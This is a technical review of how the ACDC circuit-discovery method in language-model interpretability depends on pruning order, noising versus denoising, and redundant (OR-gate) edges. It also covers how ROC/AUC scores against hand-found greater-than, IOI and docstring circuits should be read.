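Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, offer a general account of which joint effects a search can find. They consider a receiver $B$ with several senders $A_1, A_2, \dots$, and give each sender the value 1 while it is active and 0 once the experimenter has removed it. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they define three kinds of gate by the receiver's effect on the output:

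- **AND**, $B = A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots$: the receiver has a significant effect only if all senders are present.
- **OR**, $B = A_1 \vee A_2 \vee \dots$: the receiver has a significant effect as long as at least one sender is present.
- **ADDER**, $B = A_1 + A_2 + \dots$: the effect is greatest with all senders present, falls substantially if any one is missing, and disappears when all are gone.

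Chen, Yang and colleagues compare noising, which inserts corrupted values into a clean run as ACDC does, with denoising, which restores clean values in a corrupted run. They claim that both methods recover every input of an ADDER gate, but that only noising recovers every input of an AND gate and only denoising recovers every input of an OR gate.

As in the toy example, noising either input of an AND gate switches the gate off, so a greedy search keeps both inputs. With the probabilities used earlier, removing either input increases the metric by 0.368 nats, regardless of the order in which they are tested. The search finds only one input of an OR gate, again as in the toy example.

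Denoising moves the order dependence from OR gates to AND gates. Each gate starts switched off, and the search discards an edge if restoring its clean value makes little difference. Restoring either input of an OR gate switches it on, so the search keeps both edges. Restoring one input of an AND gate does nothing while the other is still corrupted, so the search discards that edge and leaves it restored. Restoring the other input then switches the gate on, so the search keeps only the edge it tests second.

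Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this on a version of the two-head toy model. They changed the MLP's function to ReLU$(x-1)$ for an AND gate and ReLU$(x)$ for an ADDER gate, where $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs. ACDC found both inputs in every case where this was predicted, and one input in the remaining cases. The test confirms the logic for a single gate with effects far larger than the threshold, which is the case the argument covers.

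Discarding an OR input makes a circuit less complete, though not necessarily less faithful. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. Researchers test completeness by removing the circuit from the full model and checking whether the behaviour disappears. If the circuit contains only one input of an OR gate, the other input stays in the model and the gate still works. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness contains all OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate. Selecting for faithfulness and small size therefore favours discarding redundant edges, even if the search tests them in combination.

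*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) derives the difference between noising and denoising without assuming particular gates. Denoising measures a component's effect by itself, while noising adds the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. For a gate with two equal inputs, both present in the clean run and absent in the corrupted one, one input changes the gate's output as follows.

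| Gate | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | −1 | 1 | −2 |

An XOR gate responds if exactly one of its inputs is present, so removing one input from the clean run switches it on. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* argues that the sign and size of the interaction can indicate more roles than AND and OR gates. ACDC's result can still depend on the order when the last column is zero. The ten small edges and the helper and suppressor have no interaction before the metric is applied, and their order dependence comes entirely from the squared loss.

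### Testing the gate argument

Chen, Yang and colleagues looked for AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They searched once with noising and once with denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured the change. The NeurIPS version gives an example of each gate, with the receiver's remaining effect measured in KL divergence.

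| Gate | Both edges present | One edge removed | Both edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The OR example is close to the simultaneous overdetermination that Mueller found missing from the literature. Edges into OR gates also came almost exclusively from heads with the same function in the hand-found circuit, as expected if the edges are redundant. But this agreement follows partly from the labelling, because an edge gets the OR label when noising did not find it, which usually means that removing it alone had little effect. Removing both edges eliminates the effect, which is stronger evidence of redundancy.

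When the search is greedy, the labels depend on the order in which edges are tested. By the paper's argument, ACDC finds one input of a two-input OR gate with noising and both with denoising. The edge found by both searches gets the label ADDER, and only the other gets the label OR. Likewise, one input of a two-input AND gate gets the label ADDER and the other gets AND, because noising finds both inputs and denoising finds only one. Reversing the test order swaps the labels within each gate. The number of edges with each label in an ACDC circuit is therefore a poor guide to how many gates of each kind the model contains.

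The claim about ADDER gates depends on the word "substantially" in the definition. Noising finds all the inputs only if each one changes the output by more than the threshold. The effects of the ten small edges add up, but ACDC loses half of these edges, and so would a denoising search with the same squared loss. If both searches run in the same order, they lose the same five edges, which then get no label.

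The scheme's definitions also do not cover a sender that reduces the receiver's effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other gates may exist, including XOR, but argue that the three labels cover all edges in the circuits they find. However, an edge can receive a label that misdescribes its gate, as happens with XOR. Removing either input from the clean run or restoring it in the corrupted one changes the output, so both searches find both edges and the scheme labels the gate an ADDER. Yet removing both inputs of an XOR gate together leaves the output unchanged, whereas removing both inputs of an ADDER does the most damage.

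The argument also assumes that the receiver feeds the output directly. Chen, Yang and colleagues state this in a footnote and explain that further gates in between would make it hard to isolate the effect of each one. In a deep model most receivers have other components after them, and the claim about AND gates then fails. Let $C$ respond if either $B_1$ or $B_2$ is on, where $B_1$ needs both $A_1$ and $A_2$, and $B_2$ needs both $A_3$ and $A_4$. Only $C$ feeds the output. ACDC reaches $C$ first. If it tests the edge from $B_1$ before the edge from $B_2$, it deletes the edge from $B_1$ and keeps the other. $B_1$ then has no path to the output, so ACDC also deletes the edges from $A_1$ and $A_2$. Three of the six edges upstream of $C$ survive, and ACDC with noising has lost both inputs of an AND gate. Testing $B_2$ first loses the other AND gate instead, and the order in which ACDC tests the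 four $A$ edges makes no difference.

Denoising has the corresponding weakness when OR gates lie behind an AND gate. The search discards one branch of the AND gate, along with every redundant input to that branch. According to the NeurIPS version, a greedy denoising search may miss OR gates in this position because it depends on the order. Pooling the edges from both searches does not always recover the whole structure. In the example with $C$, denoising keeps both edges into $C$ but only one input of each AND gate, so the pooled circuit still lacks one of the six edges.

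## What changes when the order is changed

As argued above, the order of the tests can change ACDC's result, but only experiments can show how much it does so in a trained model. The 2023 evidence is thin, and neither of two relevant observations by Conmy and colleagues shows how many edges change. They got better results on induction with increasing head order, but the graph had only 305 edges, about 1% as many as the IOI graph. They also saw the logit difference swing widely in an early version of ACDC, but within a single run, which does not compare one order with another.

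### Reordering the heads on the IOI task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on GPT-2 small and the IOI task with a threshold of 0.00398, changing only the order of the heads within each layer. They measured a circuit's accuracy as the share of prompts on which it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They kept only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so the full model's accuracy is 100%.

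| Ablation | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | IoU over all runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 353.4 | 174 | 608 | 28.6% | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,194.7 | 302 | 6,951 | 4.3% | 87.50% |

With resample ablation, about half of an average circuit appears in every run, and the rest depends on the order. With zero ablation, only 14% of an average circuit appears in every run. Chen, Jin and colleagues do not explain this difference. One possible reason is that zeros disturb many components in ways unrelated to the task, so more edges have effects close to the threshold, where earlier deletions can change whether ACDC keeps them.

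An IoU over a whole set of runs makes any two runs look more different than they are, because each additional run can only remove edges from the intersection and add edges to the union. The same paper gives an example with DiscoGP, a method that uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. Over 20 IOI runs with different random seeds, the IoU is 18.5% for the first two circuits, 2.1% for the first five, and 0.3% for all 20, although the later circuits are about the same size and quality as the earlier ones.

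The number of runs therefore matters for interpreting the ACDC result, but Chen, Jin and colleagues do not state it. Their figures still allow a rough bound for resample ablation. An average of 353.4 edges requires at least five runs, because the average of fewer whole numbers cannot round to 353.4. Besides the 174 edges common to every run, an average circuit contains 179.4 of the remaining 434 edges, so each of these appears in 41% of the runs on average. Pairs of runs overlap least if all 434 edges appear equally often. With five runs, two runs would then share about 48 of these edges on average, and with more runs they would share more. Two runs thus share at least 222 edges on average, or 63% of a typical circuit. Two random sets of 353 edges from the same graph would share about four.

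Changing only the order of the heads replaces, on average, at most about a third of the circuit. That is enough to undermine claims about individual edges, so an edge's absence from a single ACDC run is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

The experiment gives less evidence about the circuits' quality. Chen, Jin and colleagues write that reordering does not significantly harm the circuits, but for ACDC they report only the average accuracy, not its spread. An average of 90.75% could come from circuits that are all close to 91%, or from a mixture of excellent and poor ones, in which case the choice of order would matter a lot. Accuracy also depends only on the tokens for the two names, whereas ACDC's rule uses the whole distribution, so two circuits with the same accuracy may differ considerably in KL divergence. Since the layers always came in the same order, the results do not show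 what would happen if ACDC tested a component's parents in an order that mixed early and late layers.

### Circuits from different random seeds

To measure how much circuits vary, Chen, Yang and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and calculated the Hamming distance between pairs of them, which is the number of edges that are in exactly one of the two circuits. Two circuits of the same size that differ by one swapped edge have a distance of 2.

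They did this for ordinary ACDC, which uses noising, and for a modified version whose pruning rule adds the effects of noising and denoising. Their table reports only the difference between the two average distances. They did the same for edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to score all edges at once.

| Edges per circuit | ACDC, IOI | ACDC, greater-than | EAP, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
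| 100 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 4.7 |
| 2,000 | 49.5 | 55.7 | 7.9 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 136.5 | 14.5 |

The entry of 3.4 means that ordinary ACDC circuits with 100 edges were on average 3.4 edges further apart than circuits from the modified version. The average distance between ordinary ACDC's circuits could be 3.4, if the modified version always returned the same circuit, or 103.4, if the modified version's average was 100. The table shows only that this distance is at least 3.4, which is a low limit because two circuits of 100 edges can be up to 200 apart.

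It is also unclear how much of this variation comes from the order. Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute ACDC's randomness to the search order, but they do not state that the seeds change it. The EAP column suggests that the seeds change something else. EAP has no search order, and Chen, Jin and colleagues describe it as deterministic for a given set of prompts, so if the seeds changed only the order, its entries would be zero apart from numerical noise. Most likely, each seed also selects different prompts, in which case the ACDC entries mix the effects of order and data. ACDC's threshold determines the size of its circuit only indirectly, so different runs may have needed different thresholds to reach the fixed number of edges, which may have added further variation.

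Chen, Yang and colleagues observe that the randomness increases with circuit size and suggest that larger circuits contain more OR gates. But larger circuits also have more edges that can differ. As a percentage of circuit size, the IOI entries fall from 3.4% at 100 edges to 2.5% at 5,000, and the greater-than entries fall from 4.8% to 2.7%, so the table does not support the idea that order dependence grows faster than the circuit.

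### Three ways to read the differences

Researchers disagree about what it means when one method returns several circuits for the same task. The method may be defective, the model may be able to do the task in many ways, or the circuits may be superficially different descriptions of a single mechanism.

Chen, Yang and colleagues treat this variation as a defect. They argue that circuits vary because they are incomplete, since the search keeps only one input of each OR gate and chance determines which. A method that found every input would, in their view, return a more stable circuit. The Hamming distances are consistent with this. The modified version varied less at every size and on all three tasks they tested, the third of which was grammatical. But without the distances for the modified version, we can't tell whether missing OR inputs account for most of ACDC's variation or only a small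 part. Even if every OR input were found, other causes would remain, such as many small effects that add up and pairs of edges with opposing effects.

Methods that don't test edges in sequence also vary, which is another difficulty for this view. Chen, Jin and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over all edges at once, with different random seeds. When it minimised KL divergence on the IOI task, 226 edges appeared in every run and 787 in at least one. That is an IoU of 28.7%, almost the same as for ACDC under reordering, though the two sets may contain different numbers of runs. With an objective that rewarded only the right answer, the IoU fell to 5.4%, while the average accuracy rose from 96.95% to 98.65%. More edge sets can satisfy an objective that constrains the output less. Removing the greedy search would therefore not necessarily produce a unique circuit.

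Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a model contains many circuits that can each perform the same task. In their account, these alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads. Their best evidence comes from DiscoGP rather than ACDC. They used it to find one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. On IOI, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each had 100% accuracy with every other edge in the model set to zero.

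This shows that circuits with little overlap can both be accurate, but not that these two are independent. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly below chance, even though the rest of the model still contained more than 90% of the other circuit's edges. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to the task, or edges outside both circuits interfere once part of the model is gone. They also repeatedly intersected independently found IOI circuits until only 11 edges remained. These 11 alone had an accuracy of over 90%, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. This suggests that circuits with an IoU close to zero can still share a few edges that account for most of the behaviour.

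Overlap also depends on whether one counts edges or components. The two IOI circuits share only 4.1% of their edges but 64.2% of their components, so they may contain many of the same heads and MLPs, connected differently. Chen, Jin and colleagues point out that their method rewards sparse edges, not sparse components, so some overlap in components is expected.

They support their view with a mathematical argument. It assumes that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the output scores, and that the effect of a circuit is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. For circuits with $s$ edges out of $E$, the condition is

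$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D},$$

where $B$ is the largest effect an edge can have on any score, $\delta$ is the difference one is willing to ignore, and $D$ is the number of scores compared across all prompts. The proof counts one edge per head or MLP, which makes 156 for GPT-2 small. If the tolerance $\delta$ equals $B$, the condition then holds only up to $D = 21$, which is enough to compare the scores of two names on ten prompts. Guaranteeing that the two circuits also have little overlap requires a stricter condition.

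A more serious gap in the argument is that two circuits can have nearly the same effect on the scores and both be far from the full model. The proof rules this out by assuming that each circuit shifts the full model's scores by less than half the margin between the best answer and the next best. A circuit that meets this condition always gives the same answer as the full model, so the theorem assumes that the circuits are faithful rather than proving it. The theorem makes it plausible that a large model has many equivalent circuits, but it does not show that the circuits ACDC finds in different orders are among them.

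### Different edges, one mechanism

The third reading comes from a study that changed the data, not the order. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token. The prompt contains five random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and the same five tokens again, and the model must continue with the target. In the corrupted prompt, random tokens replace the repeated five tokens.

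Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted tokens into four bands by how common they are in the models' training data, and added a control condition that drew from all four. They generated three sets of prompts for each condition and ran ACDC once on each set for each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits. If the models handled rare and common tokens differently, circuits from different bands should differ more than circuits from the same band.

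Pairs of circuits from different token-frequency bands overlapped only slightly less than pairs from the same band. In the smallest model, the average IoU was 0.763 for different bands and 0.795 for the same band. In the largest, the averages were 0.366 and 0.385. Most of the variation therefore appeared even when token frequency stayed the same. Of the edges that ACDC found in only one condition, just 1–2% appeared in all three draws of that condition.

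New prompts alone can also change a large part of a circuit. Two circuits from new prompts in the same band had an IoU of 0.589 in Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small. Two average ACDC circuits from different head orders have an IoU of at least about 0.46 by the bound above. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and the Pythia graphs treat each head as a single node. Still, if someone reruns ACDC with both a new order and new prompts, the prompts may account for part of the difference.

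Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges that differed between conditions served different functions. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own, depending on the model, whereas specialised edges would be expected to help mainly with the tokens on which ACDC had found them. Random sets of the same number of edges contributed almost nothing. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that ACDC samples from a class of interchangeable edge sets that all implement the same computation.

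The edges common to every condition recovered only 13.7% to 71.4% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. Requiring an edge to appear in all runs, rather than most, excludes any edge that even one run misses. The 174 edges common to all of Chen, Jin and colleagues' ACDC runs may therefore also understate how much of the circuit is stable.

To check that their procedure could detect specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. One cue meant the model had to copy from the prompt, and the other meant it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Direct ablations in six of these models confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The procedure detected both the difference in structure and the difference in function, so it is less likely to have missed specialisation in the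 Pythia models. It could still have missed very small effects, and it did not look for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that greedy pruning has to choose among redundant edges, and that small differences in the data change which ones it keeps. Changing the order could have the same effect, but they did not report trying it. They asked whether a model uses different mechanisms for different inputs, while reordering raises the question of whether two circuits use different mechanisms for the same input. A test of transfer between inputs cannot settle that. If a model had two separate ways of copying a token, and both worked for rare and common tokens, circuits for either would transfer perfectly.

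### Evidence that would tell them apart

Both readings can be true, since a model may be redundant and a search may also make mistakes. Whether a missing redundant edge counts as a mistake depends partly on whether the circuit is meant to be faithful or complete.

A simple way to test whether order dependence is a defect would be to combine the circuits from two orders and measure the combination's KL divergence from the full model. If the circuits differ only in interchangeable inputs to OR gates, adding the missing edges should change little. If each order has discarded different small contributions to the same effect, the combination should be closer to the full model than either circuit alone. If one circuit has lost a helper and a suppressor while the other has kept the helper, the combination may be further from the full model than the smaller circuit, because it restores the helper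 without the suppressor that offset it. Chen, Jin and colleagues' runs would allow this comparison, since they used the same model, task and threshold. Running ACDC in many orders on a model built to solve a task in exactly one way would also help, because any variation between the circuits would then come from the search.

Testing whether two circuits are independent requires removing one while leaving the other intact. An experimenter could delete from the full model the edges that belong only to circuit A, then separately delete those that belong only to circuit B. If the model can still perform the task in both cases, each circuit can support the task without the edges unique to the other. If it fails in both cases, the circuits depend on each other in some way, however few edges they share. The removal test by Chen, Jin and colleagues does not show whether the circuits are independent,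 because it also removed the shared edges.

Even two independent circuits might carry out the same algorithm with different components. Testing this requires comparing what happens inside them. In the IOI task, for example, an experimenter could replace the signal that marks the repeated name in one circuit with the corresponding signal from the other and check whether the output changes as expected. It would be easier to compare the circuits' errors prompt by prompt. Two circuits with 90% accuracy that fail on different prompts do not compute the same function, while two that fail on the same prompts may well be versions of one mechanism.

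## Recovery of the greater-than and docstring circuits, and how recovery is scored

Comparing ACDC's circuits with each other shows how much they vary, but not whether any of them is right. To judge correctness, Conmy and colleagues compared them with circuits found by hand, and several later papers have reused their scoring method. Test order is only one of many possible causes of a low score, and circuits can depend on it even when they score well.

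### The ROC score

The score treats circuit discovery as a classification problem. Each edge of the full graph $G$ either belongs to the hand-found circuit $R$ or does not, and ACDC either keeps it or deletes it. Two rates describe the circuit $H$ that ACDC returns:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{|H \setminus R|}{|G \setminus R|}.$$

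The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of the hand-found edges that ACDC keeps. The false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Raising the threshold usually lowers both rates. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at a range of thresholds and plotted one point per run, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the true positive rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. A perfect method scores 1, and random choices score about 0.5 if the points are close together.

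ROC curves suit methods that rank every edge, because relaxing the cut-off can only add edges. ACDC runs a new search at each threshold, and a lower threshold can delete an edge that a higher one kept. Suppose that removing edge $x$ alone adds 0.005 nats, removing $y$ alone adds 0.002, and removing both adds 0.368. If ACDC tests $x$ first, it deletes $x$ and keeps $y$ at a threshold of 0.01, but keeps $x$ and deletes $y$ at 0.003.

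Conmy and colleagues leave out of the curve any run that another run beats on both rates. They join the remaining points with steps, assuming the worst about the thresholds in between, so the false positive rate rises first and the true positive rate rises only at the next point. The AUC therefore reflects the best runs of a sweep and cannot exceed the highest true positive rate that any run reached. Stopping a sweep before the thresholds are low enough lowers its AUC, even if every circuit it found was accurate.

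AUC can be high even when most of a recovered circuit's edges are outside the reference. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges in this graph, and the hand-found greater-than reference contains 262 of them. A false positive rate of 1% therefore means about 327 extra edges, more than the whole reference. A run that kept 85% of the reference at that rate would look excellent on the curve, yet about 60% of its edges would be outside the reference.

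Superfluous edges in a hand-found reference circuit can also lower a good search's score much more than missing edges do. Suppose that 100 of the 262 reference edges play no part in the task. A search that found the other 162 before anything else would pick up these 100 only by chance, and its AUC would be about 0.81. Suppose instead that the reference lacks 100 edges that do matter. Finding them would raise the false positive rate by only 0.3 percentage points, which would barely change the AUC.

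### The 2023 scores

Conmy and colleagues report these edge-level AUCs for ACDC.

| Ablation | Metric | Docstring | Greater-than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Resample | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
| Zero | KL divergence | 0.906 | 0.701 | 0.539 |
| Zero | Task metric | 0.929 | 0.491 | 0.447 |

The task metric is the logit difference for docstring and IOI. For greater-than, it is the probability difference, which is the total probability of the years after the start year minus that of the other years. With resample ablation, KL divergence gives a higher score than the task metric on all three tasks. The paper says ACDC does better on docstring with the task metric, but its table gives 0.972 for the task metric and 0.982 for KL divergence.

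Changing the metric nearly halves the greater-than score, to 0.461. A sweep whose largest circuit contained 46% of the reference edges and nothing else would score about the same, so this score does not necessarily mean that ACDC did worse than chance. With the task metric, lowering the threshold also cannot recover edges whose removal raises the probability difference.

On greater-than, the scores of HISP and Subnetwork Probing, the two methods that Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC, barely change with the metric. HISP scores 0.693 with KL divergence and 0.706 with the task metric, and Subnetwork Probing scores 0.806 and 0.812. Neither method tests edges in sequence, but both also differ from ACDC in selecting components and then counting every edge between them, so the comparison doesn't show that sequential search caused ACDC's drop. The reference circuit also joins whole groups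 of components, which favours methods that do the same. When Conmy and colleagues scored components instead of edges, ACDC reached 0.766 with the task metric, close to Subnetwork Probing's 0.811. ACDC had apparently found most of the right components but fewer of the reference edges between them.

Zero ablation lowers five of the six scores in the table, but it raises ACDC's AUCs on the two tiny compiled transformers from 0.679 and 0.200 to 1.000.

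None of these scores measures order dependence. According to the paper's main text, each sweep varied the threshold under one parent order. Repeating a sweep in another order would reveal some order effects but could miss others. In the earlier example of ten equal edges, a run in the reverse order keeps the other five, but if all ten are in the reference, both runs have the same true positive rate.

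A stable AUC is weak evidence of a stable circuit, because redundancy can lower the AUC by the same amount in every order. Suppose a reference of 100 edges includes ten perfectly redundant pairs. At any positive threshold, ACDC removes at least one edge from each pair, so neither the true positive rate nor the AUC can exceed 90%. This limit is the same in every order, even though different edges may be missing.

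### Greater-than: 68 of 262 edges

The best-known greater-than result comes from a run with 100 prompts and a threshold of 0.01585. ACDC kept 68 edges, all in the hand-found circuit, and found all five of the circuit's component types. For example, it found a path from the first MLP through middle-layer heads to the late MLPs. A type can count as found even if ACDC keeps only some of its members, so this is a weaker result than finding every component.

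The reference has 262 edges, so ACDC missed 194 of them and its recall was 26%. The AUC depends heavily on the other runs in the sweep. Alone, this run would give an AUC of only 0.26, because it had no false positives and a true positive rate of 0.26.

This run used the probability difference rather than KL divergence, so it belongs to the sweep that scored 0.461. At its threshold, ACDC deletes any edge whose removal lowers the probability difference by less than about 1.6 percentage points. The full model scored 84% on the prompts that Conmy and colleagues used to check the reference. If the 262 edges contributed equally to those 84 points and their effects added up, each would contribute 0.32 points, and ACDC would delete them all in any order. Real edges don't contribute equally, but the threshold alone could plausibly account for much of the low recall.

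Many of the missing edges may also never have been part of the mechanism. Hanna and colleagues drew their circuit as groups of components with connections between the groups. Conmy and colleagues turned this into a list of edges by joining each member of one group to each member of any group connected with it. They also joined the last four MLPs to each other, and where one head feeds another, they included separate edges to the second head's queries, keys and values. A connection from a group of four heads to a group of three therefore becomes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 edges. If the information travels only through the values, 24 of these edges are unnecessary, and a search that found exactly the right 12 would have a recall of one third.

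An edge in the reference may thus be missing from ACDC's circuit because it is redundant or weak, or because it should not have been in the reference. Further runs could help distinguish these cases.

| Why the edge is missing | New order, same threshold | Same order, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Another edge can replace it | May return while the other disappears | Returns only if the redundancy is partial |
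| Its effect is too weak whatever else is gone | Stays missing | Returns |
| It plays no part in the task | Stays missing | Returns no sooner than other irrelevant edges |

The middle row describes an edge that falls below the threshold in every context. Many edges with small effects that add up under KL divergence can behave like the edge in the first row, because earlier deletions determine which of them survive. Conmy and colleagues did not sort the 194 missing edges this way. Measuring the probability difference of the 68-edge circuit by itself would also help. The reference circuit reaches 72%, so if the smaller circuit came close to that, the missing edges would together contribute little.

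The reference circuit performs worse than the full model, with a probability difference of 72% compared with 84%, and has a KL divergence of 0.078 nats. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, provide some evidence that it lacks components. They trained a small network to compress the outputs of attention heads into discrete codes, then selected the heads that produced codes found only on clean prompts. Their greater-than circuit has 29 heads, including several in the last two layers that Hanna and colleagues had left out. With all other heads corrupted, it reached a probability difference of 76.5%, compared with 71.3% for the heads found by hand and 77.0% for the full model.

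This comparison does not show that the additional heads belong in the circuit. A larger circuit may score better simply because it leaves more of the model intact. O'Neill and Bui tested random sets of 29 heads from outside their circuit, which performed very badly, but a more informative control would add random heads to the hand-found ones. They also suggest that the late heads may only appear to do what the MLPs actually do.

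### Docstring: a close match to a poor circuit

Conmy and colleagues compare the docstring circuits in more detail. The table shows their reconstruction of the hand-found circuit, three circuits found by ACDC, and the hand-found heads with all connections between them.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence (nats) | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
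| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Eight hand-found heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-found edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

At a threshold of 0.095, ACDC returned 34 edges, compared with 37 in the reference circuit (39 in one passage of the paper). Conmy and colleagues describe the two circuits as very similar, but the edge counts do not show how many edges they share. Comparing their heads is more informative. Both circuits contain heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. ACDC also found head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had later added to improve their circuit's performance without knowing where it connected.

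ACDC left out heads 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, three of the eight found by hand. According to Conmy and colleagues, heads 0.2 and 0.4 are not relevant to these prompts, and Heimersheim and Janiak had added them by hand. O'Neill and Bui's method, which doesn't test edges, does not select these two heads either. Including them in the hand-found circuit was most likely a mistake. Conmy and colleagues had already excluded both heads from the 37-edge reference, so their absence does not lower ACDC's score.

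More seriously, the reference has a mean logit difference of −1.6, so on average it favours a wrong argument name, whereas the full model favours the right one. The 34-edge circuit also favours a wrong name. ACDC had to keep many more edges to produce a circuit that favours the right one, and most of these count as errors in the AUC. Even if the 258-edge circuit contained the entire reference, its other 221 edges would give it a false positive rate of 16%. The AUC of 0.982 thus shows that ACDC recovers edges that Heimersheim and Janiak considered important, but those edges are not enough for the task.

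The mismatch between score and performance is even clearer with zero ablation. Using logit difference as the metric and a threshold of 0.067, ACDC returned 177 edges with a KL divergence of 3.35 nats and a logit difference of −2.9. The sweep that included this setting still had an AUC of 0.929.

### Why head 1.2 is missing

Of the docstring heads that ACDC missed, only head 1.2 might provide evidence about the effect of pruning order. Heimersheim and Janiak considered this head helpful but not essential. With the same metric, ACDC missed it at a threshold of 0.095 and found it at 0.005. ACDC also found it when using the logit difference, but that run also used a different threshold, which isn't comparable with the others because it is in logits rather than nats.

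The thresholds alone could explain these results. If removing the head's most important edge adds between 0.005 and 0.095 nats, regardless of which edges ACDC has already deleted, ACDC keeps the edge at the lower threshold and removes it at the higher one. Conmy and colleagues likewise suggest that the head may matter less than the others.

But partial redundancy would produce the same pattern. If heads 1.0 and 1.2 can largely replace each other as inputs to a later component, ACDC may keep both at 0.005 but only the one it tests second at 0.095. Head 1.2's return at a lower threshold therefore doesn't show whether the head is weak or was pruned at the higher threshold because another head could partly replace it.

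The second possibility is worth checking because of how the heads are numbered. If the docstring runs followed the decreasing head order given in the paper's main text, ACDC tested the edge from head 1.2 before the corresponding edge from head 1.0, and the head it tested first is the one that disappeared. With only two heads, this could easily be a coincidence, and the published results don't show that the two perform the same function. A run at 0.095 with the head order reversed would settle this for the pair. The order would be responsible if head 1.2 appeared and head 1.0 disappeared, but a weak effect would be the better explanation if head 1.2 stayed missing.

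### Later runs and benchmarks

Later comparisons rank ACDC very differently, even when they use the same three tasks. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) compared ACDC with edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient-based method. EAP had the highest AUC on greater-than and IOI, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on docstring.

EAP's better score on greater-than does not show that pruning order was ACDC's problem, even though EAP has no order dependence. EAP scores edges on the intact model, so it should miss both inputs of a perfect OR gate, while ACDC keeps one. If perfect redundancy were the main reason ACDC misses edges, EAP should do worse. EAP also ranks every edge, so its curve has many more points than a sweep of separate ACDC runs and loses less area to the steps between them. Syed and colleagues add that mistakes in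 human-found circuits make the measurement noisier.

Results are no more consistent when researchers score components instead of edges. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that ACDC was the slowest method tested and had no advantage in AUC on any task. *IBCircuit* (2026), which introduces a method that limits how much information each component passes on, reports that ACDC recovers the greater-than circuit better than the new method but the IOI circuit less well. It suggests that greater-than may be harder for the new method because many years are correct.

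Measuring performance instead of overlap can also change the ranking. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with a refined version of EAP, which averages gradients between the corrupted and clean inputs, on a token-copying task. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP variant's circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. This shows that a method can find good circuits without leading the ROC comparisons. It does not contradict the results of Syed and colleagues, who used different models and a different task.

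*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to speed up ACDC by using lower numerical precision for most of the model. Its baselines include new runs of ordinary ACDC and HISP on all three tasks, and the ACDC runs gave the most puzzling result. The table compares the AUCs from these baselines with those from 2023.

| Task and metric | ACDC, 2023 | ACDC, 2025 | HISP, 2023 | HISP, 2025 |
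|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring, KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.95 | 0.805 | 0.81 |
| Docstring, task metric | 0.972 | 0.94 | 0.821 | 0.82 |
| Greater-than, KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.91 | 0.693 | 0.70 |
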